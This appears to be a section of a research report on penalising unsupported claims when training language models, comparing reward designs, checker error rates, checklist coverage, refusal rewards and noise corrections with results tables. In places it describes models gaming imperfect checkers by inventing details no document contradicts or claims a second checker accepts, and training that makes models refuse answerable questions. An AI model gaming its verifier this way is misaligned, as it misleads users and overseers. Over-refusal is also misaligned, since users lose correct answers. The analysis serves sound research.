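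A penalty on unsupported claims can be justified even when half of them are true, if errors are harmful enough. If a false claim does ten times as much harm as a true one does good, removing unsupported claims is worthwhile when more than one in eleven is false. That ratio of harm to good is plausible in medicine, but not for a list of ideas that the reader will check anyway.

Without evidence, even a careful reader cannot tell a true detail from an invented one, and so has to set both aside. Also, if the module does not penalise unsupported claims, a model can make its answers look more informative by inventing details that no document contradicts.

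This argument applies best to claims with no evidence anywhere. A checker's failure to find support is a much weaker reason for a penalty. Of the 21 correct steps in the 2024 study, 13 had relevant evidence and needed only some reasoning or background knowledge, such as that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery. For six others, the search returned irrelevant passages. A reader could have checked many of these claims, although the checker could not.

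## How can a penalty be designed to spare correct answers?

A penalty spares correct answers if a model still gains by stating a claim that is probably true. Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and silence earns 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, stating the claim earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

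*Only Say What You Know* proves a general form of this rule. It also shows that if the estimate of $p$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$, applying the rule with that estimate loses at most $(1+\lambda)\,\varepsilon$ points per claim.

### How false rejections raise the threshold

In training, the points depend on the checker's verdict and not on the truth. If the checker wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct claims and wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect ones, the condition becomes

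$$p > \frac{\lambda/(1+\lambda) - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

The table shows the thresholds for a checker that never accepts a wrong claim. It uses the earlier illustrative false rejection rates of 6% for ordinary claims and 46% for unusual ones.

| Cost of a rejected claim (λ) | Perfect checker | Ordinary claim, 6% false rejections | Unusual claim, 46% false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% | 62% |
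| 1 | 50% | 53% | 93% |
| 4 | 80% | 85% | Never worth stating |

With $\lambda = 4$, the model should leave out the unusual claim even if the claim is certain to be correct, because stating it earns an average of 0.54 − 4 × 0.46 = −1.3 points. In general, a type of correct claim is worth stating only if the checker rejects less than $1/(1+\lambda)$ of such claims. At the false rejection rate of roughly 27% from the VeriScore audit, $\lambda$ would have to stay below 2.7 for correct claims to be worth stating.

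A very small $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because checkers also accept false claims. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a claim with a one-in-three chance of acceptance breaks even. The leading decision models of 2026 accept about a third of unsupported claims, so a model trained on their verdicts would lose nothing by inventing details.

### Rewarding coverage as well as support

The threshold rule treats silence as costless, but an answer that leaves out what the user asked for is a bad answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, therefore gave each training question a checklist of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist, and a third model merged the two into one with at most 25 points. If an answer covers $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

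$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\, r_c/r_t & \text{if a required point is missing} \\ 0.8 + 0.2\, o_c/o_t & \text{if all required points are there} \end{cases}$$

A checklist without optional points gives at most 0.8. The researchers compared five rewards:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | $G$ |
| Grounding and general measures of detail | $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1R$ |
| Grounding and checklist | $0.5G + 0.5C$ |
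| Soft combination | $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R$ |
| Checklist only | $C$ |

$G$ is 1 if a language-model judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. $F$ is the number of supported sentences. $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one that the untrained model wrote.

Wang and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a source document. They tested grounding and coverage on questions about documents, on requests for detailed answers, and on biographies written with and without the person's Wikipedia article. They also measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model's creative writing to that of a fixed competitor, and the share of tasks solved on CL-bench, which uses checklists for grading. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

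| | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding and general measures | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Soft combination | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
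| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, but it lowered coverage and halved the creative-writing win rate. The soft combination improved on the untrained model on every measure, though its gain in grounding was only 30% as large.

About 70% of the fall in average coverage comes from the biographies written without the Wikipedia article. Coverage there fell from about 0.39 to under 0.05 with all five rewards, even the one based only on coverage. On the other three test sets, rewarding grounding alone lowered coverage from 0.48 to 0.43, while the soft combination raised it to 0.65.

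The second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, showed a similar pattern:

| | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Grounding and general measures | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
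| Grounding and checklist | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Soft combination | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Checklist only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

The paper's results for individual test sets don't quite match this table. Based on those results, the rows for "grounding only" and "grounding and general measures" appear to be swapped, and the soft combination's grounding score is about 0.45. Neither discrepancy changes the main finding that both rewards without a checklist severely reduced coverage. In early runs with grounding alone, this model's answers shrank within a few steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short answers.

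#### What the checklist does for an unusual fact

The formulas show how much protection a single sentence gets. Suppose an answer is fully grounded so far and the checklist has ten required points. Under the soft combination, a sentence that covers one more point adds 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032. If the judge finds the sentence unsupported, the answer loses 0.5. The sentence is worth adding only if it has at least a 94% chance of passing. With grounding alone, a sentence is worth adding only if it is certain to pass.

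A true fact that isn't on the checklist carries the same risk but adds no reward, unless it makes the judge prefer the whole answer. Facts that neither checklist writer thought of are more likely to be unusual, so the checklist mainly protects expected content. The binary grounding term can also be too lenient, because once an answer contains one unsupported sentence, further ones add no penalty.

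Coverage measures how much of the expected content an answer includes, and creative writing contains few checkable claims, so both are only partial proxies for correct but unusual answers. A direct test would identify true claims that were rare in the model's answers before training and count how many remained afterwards.

### What the other remedies spare and let through

| Remedy | Correct answers it spares | Errors it lets through | Correct answers still at risk |
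|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise only contradicted claims | True claims that no document mentions | Invented details that no document contradicts | Claims that the verifier wrongly marks as contradicted |
| Give credit for abstention | None directly | Few, because silence is safe | Answers that the model knows but is unsure of |
| Label reliability before answering | Claims in mostly supported reasoning steps | False claims in those steps | True claims for which the search found no support |
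| Weight verdicts by reliability, as FARCA does | Claims with doubtful verdicts in good responses | False claims with doubtful verdicts in good responses | Claims in below-average responses |
| Correct for average error rates | None in particular | The same errors as before | Types of answer that the checker often rejects |
| Recheck rejected claims | Claims that a second checker can confirm | False claims that the second checker accepts | Claims that both checkers reject |

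The benefit of treating "not enough evidence" as neutral depends on how often the evidence contradicts false claims. Suppose a supported claim earns 1, a contradicted one costs 4 and an undecided one earns nothing. The search finds support for 54% of true unusual claims and contradicts none of them. If it contradicts 10% of false claims and supports none, stating an unusual claim is worthwhile when

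$$0.54\,p > 4 \times 0.10\,(1-p)$$

or when $p$ is above 43%. The strict penalty with $\lambda = 4$ would have suppressed the claim at any probability. But if the search contradicts only 2% of false claims, the threshold drops to 13%, and the model gains by stating claims that are probably false. A rate that low is plausible for invented details, which reference works rarely contradict.

### Labelling reliability before answering

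Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, leaves the model free to consider doubtful facts in its reasoning and filters them out of the answer. The researchers built the training data in four steps:

1. A reasoning model answers questions from an online forum.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step and calculates the share with support.
3. The program labels the step "reliable" if the share reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
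4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what rests on reliable steps and softening or removing the rest.

The model then learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. When it answers a new question, it writes the labels itself, without a search. Smaller models have a second training stage, in which a larger trained model guides them on their own outputs. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new.

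These are Qwen3-8B's averages over five benchmarks, with VeriScore as the measure:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Training to abstain | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| The same with the second stage | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |

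The method raised precision by about ten points and lowered recall by three to six. The recall figures may understate the lost detail, because Qwen3-8B's answers became 63% shorter and VeriScore stops counting supported claims once an answer reaches the budget $K$. The comparison with the two reinforcement-learning rewards is also uncertain. Binary RAR barely changed precision here, but in its developers' tests it cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate in long answers by more than a third.

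Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. If the share of supported claims in a step equals the chance that a claim is true, these thresholds correspond to a $\lambda$ between 0.67 and 1. But VeriScore can fail to find support for an unusual claim that is true. Suppose the model is 95% likely to be right about an obscure fact, but the step scores only 0.3, below either threshold. With $\lambda = 1$, leaving the fact out gives up an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points. Because the model learns to predict VeriScore's labels, it may learn to rate claims as unreliable across whole subjects that the search covers poorly.

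Labelling a doubtful claim has an advantage over using a reward because the claim stays in the reasoning. GPT-5 could also soften such a claim instead of deleting it. A reader who wants unusual ideas could ask to see the claims marked unreliable, although the researchers didn't test this use.

### Rewards for refusing

An earlier paper from the same group as *From Refuse to Richness* rewards a model for recognising questions it can't answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering is therefore worthwhile above a 10% chance of being right. The point values of other methods in this report imply very different thresholds:

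| Reward | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Answering is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorVer | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Refusal reward of Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never (a tie at 100%) |

Even at the low threshold of 10%, Qwen3-4B refused many obscure questions. On SimpleQA, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% of the questions, and its correct answers fell by a third, from 2.7% to 1.8%. It was right on 12% of the questions it still attempted. On the easier TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

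For long answers, the main term of the reward is 1 if the evidence supports every claim and 0 otherwise. Answers that offer little detail lose up to 0.2. Multiplying the reported number of claims by their accuracy gives these averages per answer:

| | Supported claims, before → after | Unsupported claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Detailed answers (LongFact) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
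| Biographies (FActScore) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

In the first two tests, most claims were already supported, and the model lost about three supported claims for each unsupported one it removed. On biographies, where most claims had been unsupported, it removed ten unsupported claims and gained a supported one. An all-or-nothing reward is therefore most useful where the model is often wrong, since the model loses the most supported claims where it is usually right.

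The researchers tried to restore the lost detail by rewarding the model for the number of claims it made relative to the original model. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the penalties they compared.

They also found that refusals depended on the prompt. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an explicit instruction to say "I don't know". When the test prompts left out the instruction, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. This dependence is a weakness if users expect caution by default, but it could also be useful, because a developer could include the instruction for medical questions and omit it when a user asks for unusual suggestions.

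### Correcting for known error rates

A statistical correction keeps the checker's verdicts but adjusts the rewards to account for its average errors. This correction may still be needed even with more computing power. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added false acceptances and false rejections to the rewards of two small models learning maths. The resulting gap in accuracy persisted even when the models sampled many more responses per question.

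Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two corrections. The backward correction uses both error rates to calculate a reward that is right on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use the same idea. If $\tilde r$ is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

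$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, an accepted answer gets 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.75 = −0.07. On average, a correct answer then gets 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07 = 1, and a wrong one gets 0.05 × 1.27 − 0.95 × 0.07 = 0.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use either Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, or an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

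They estimated the error rates of two reward models on a fifth of a set of grade-school maths problems, using correct answers and copies of them with altered numbers. One reward model rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. The other rejected 32% and accepted 22%. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points across two small language models.

Run-to-run variation may account for some of these gains. The researchers also applied the correction to ordinary GRPO without adjusting the standard deviation, which should have no effect. But in one case accuracy differed from the uncorrected run by 3.7 points (72.8% against 76.5%), a larger difference than two of the four reported gains.

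#### Why an average rate doesn't help unusual answers

With Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, $1/(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, but it scales the penalty for wrongly rejected answers by as much as the penalty for rightly rejected ones.

Take the earlier checker that accepts a common correct answer 98% of the time, an unusual one 65% of the time and a wrong one never. Its average false rejection rate was 7.5%. Dividing by 0.925 gives the common answer an average reward of 1.06 and the unusual one 0.70, although both should get 1. With β = 0.5, the optimum becomes:

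| | Start | No correction | Correction with the average rate | Separate rate for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Unusual correct | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The average correction reduces wrong answers slightly and also makes the unusual answer slightly rarer. Only separate rates restore the balance.

El Mansouri and colleagues leave separate rates for different questions to future work. Such rates would help with a checker like the one that rejects half of the correct answers to hard problems and almost none to easy ones, but not here, where both answers belong to the same question. The correction would need a rate for each type of answer. Estimating that rate would require finding correct answers of that type that the checker rejects, and a calibration set of standard answers contains few of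 them.

Correcting for a checker's average error rate can improve overall accuracy even when the errors are concentrated in certain answer formats. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers in some formats, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which needs only the false rejection rate, and 20.4 without it. The score doesn't show whether the model kept using the rejected formats. With real checkers, the gains over an uncorrected rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, where the reference answers repeated the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

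### Rechecking rejected claims

Cai and colleagues estimate the false rejection rate during training by sending some of the rejected answers to a small language model for a second check. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of them is enough. A developer can also use the second verdict to reinstate answers, as the TinyV study did in mathematics, which added only 6% to the time per training step. Gupta and Joshi's review also describes a similar combination of a rule-based checker and a model, which gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 26%.

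Rechecking can correct errors that fall on one type of answer, because it changes individual verdicts. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, the first checker flags 90 true claims and 90 false ones. If a second checker is right about 90% of each group, it clears 81 true claims and 9 false ones. That leaves penalties on 9 true claims and 81 false ones, so the share of penalties that fall on true claims drops from 50% to 10%.

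This calculation assumes that the second checker is as accurate on claims the first one got wrong as it is on other claims. A checker with the same search index would miss the same little-known subjects and confirm most of the false rejections, so the second check needs different sources, a longer search or a human reviewer. The policy can also learn to make false claims that the second checker reliably accepts, because they earn the full reward. The TinyV study doesn't report how often its second checker accepts wrong answers.
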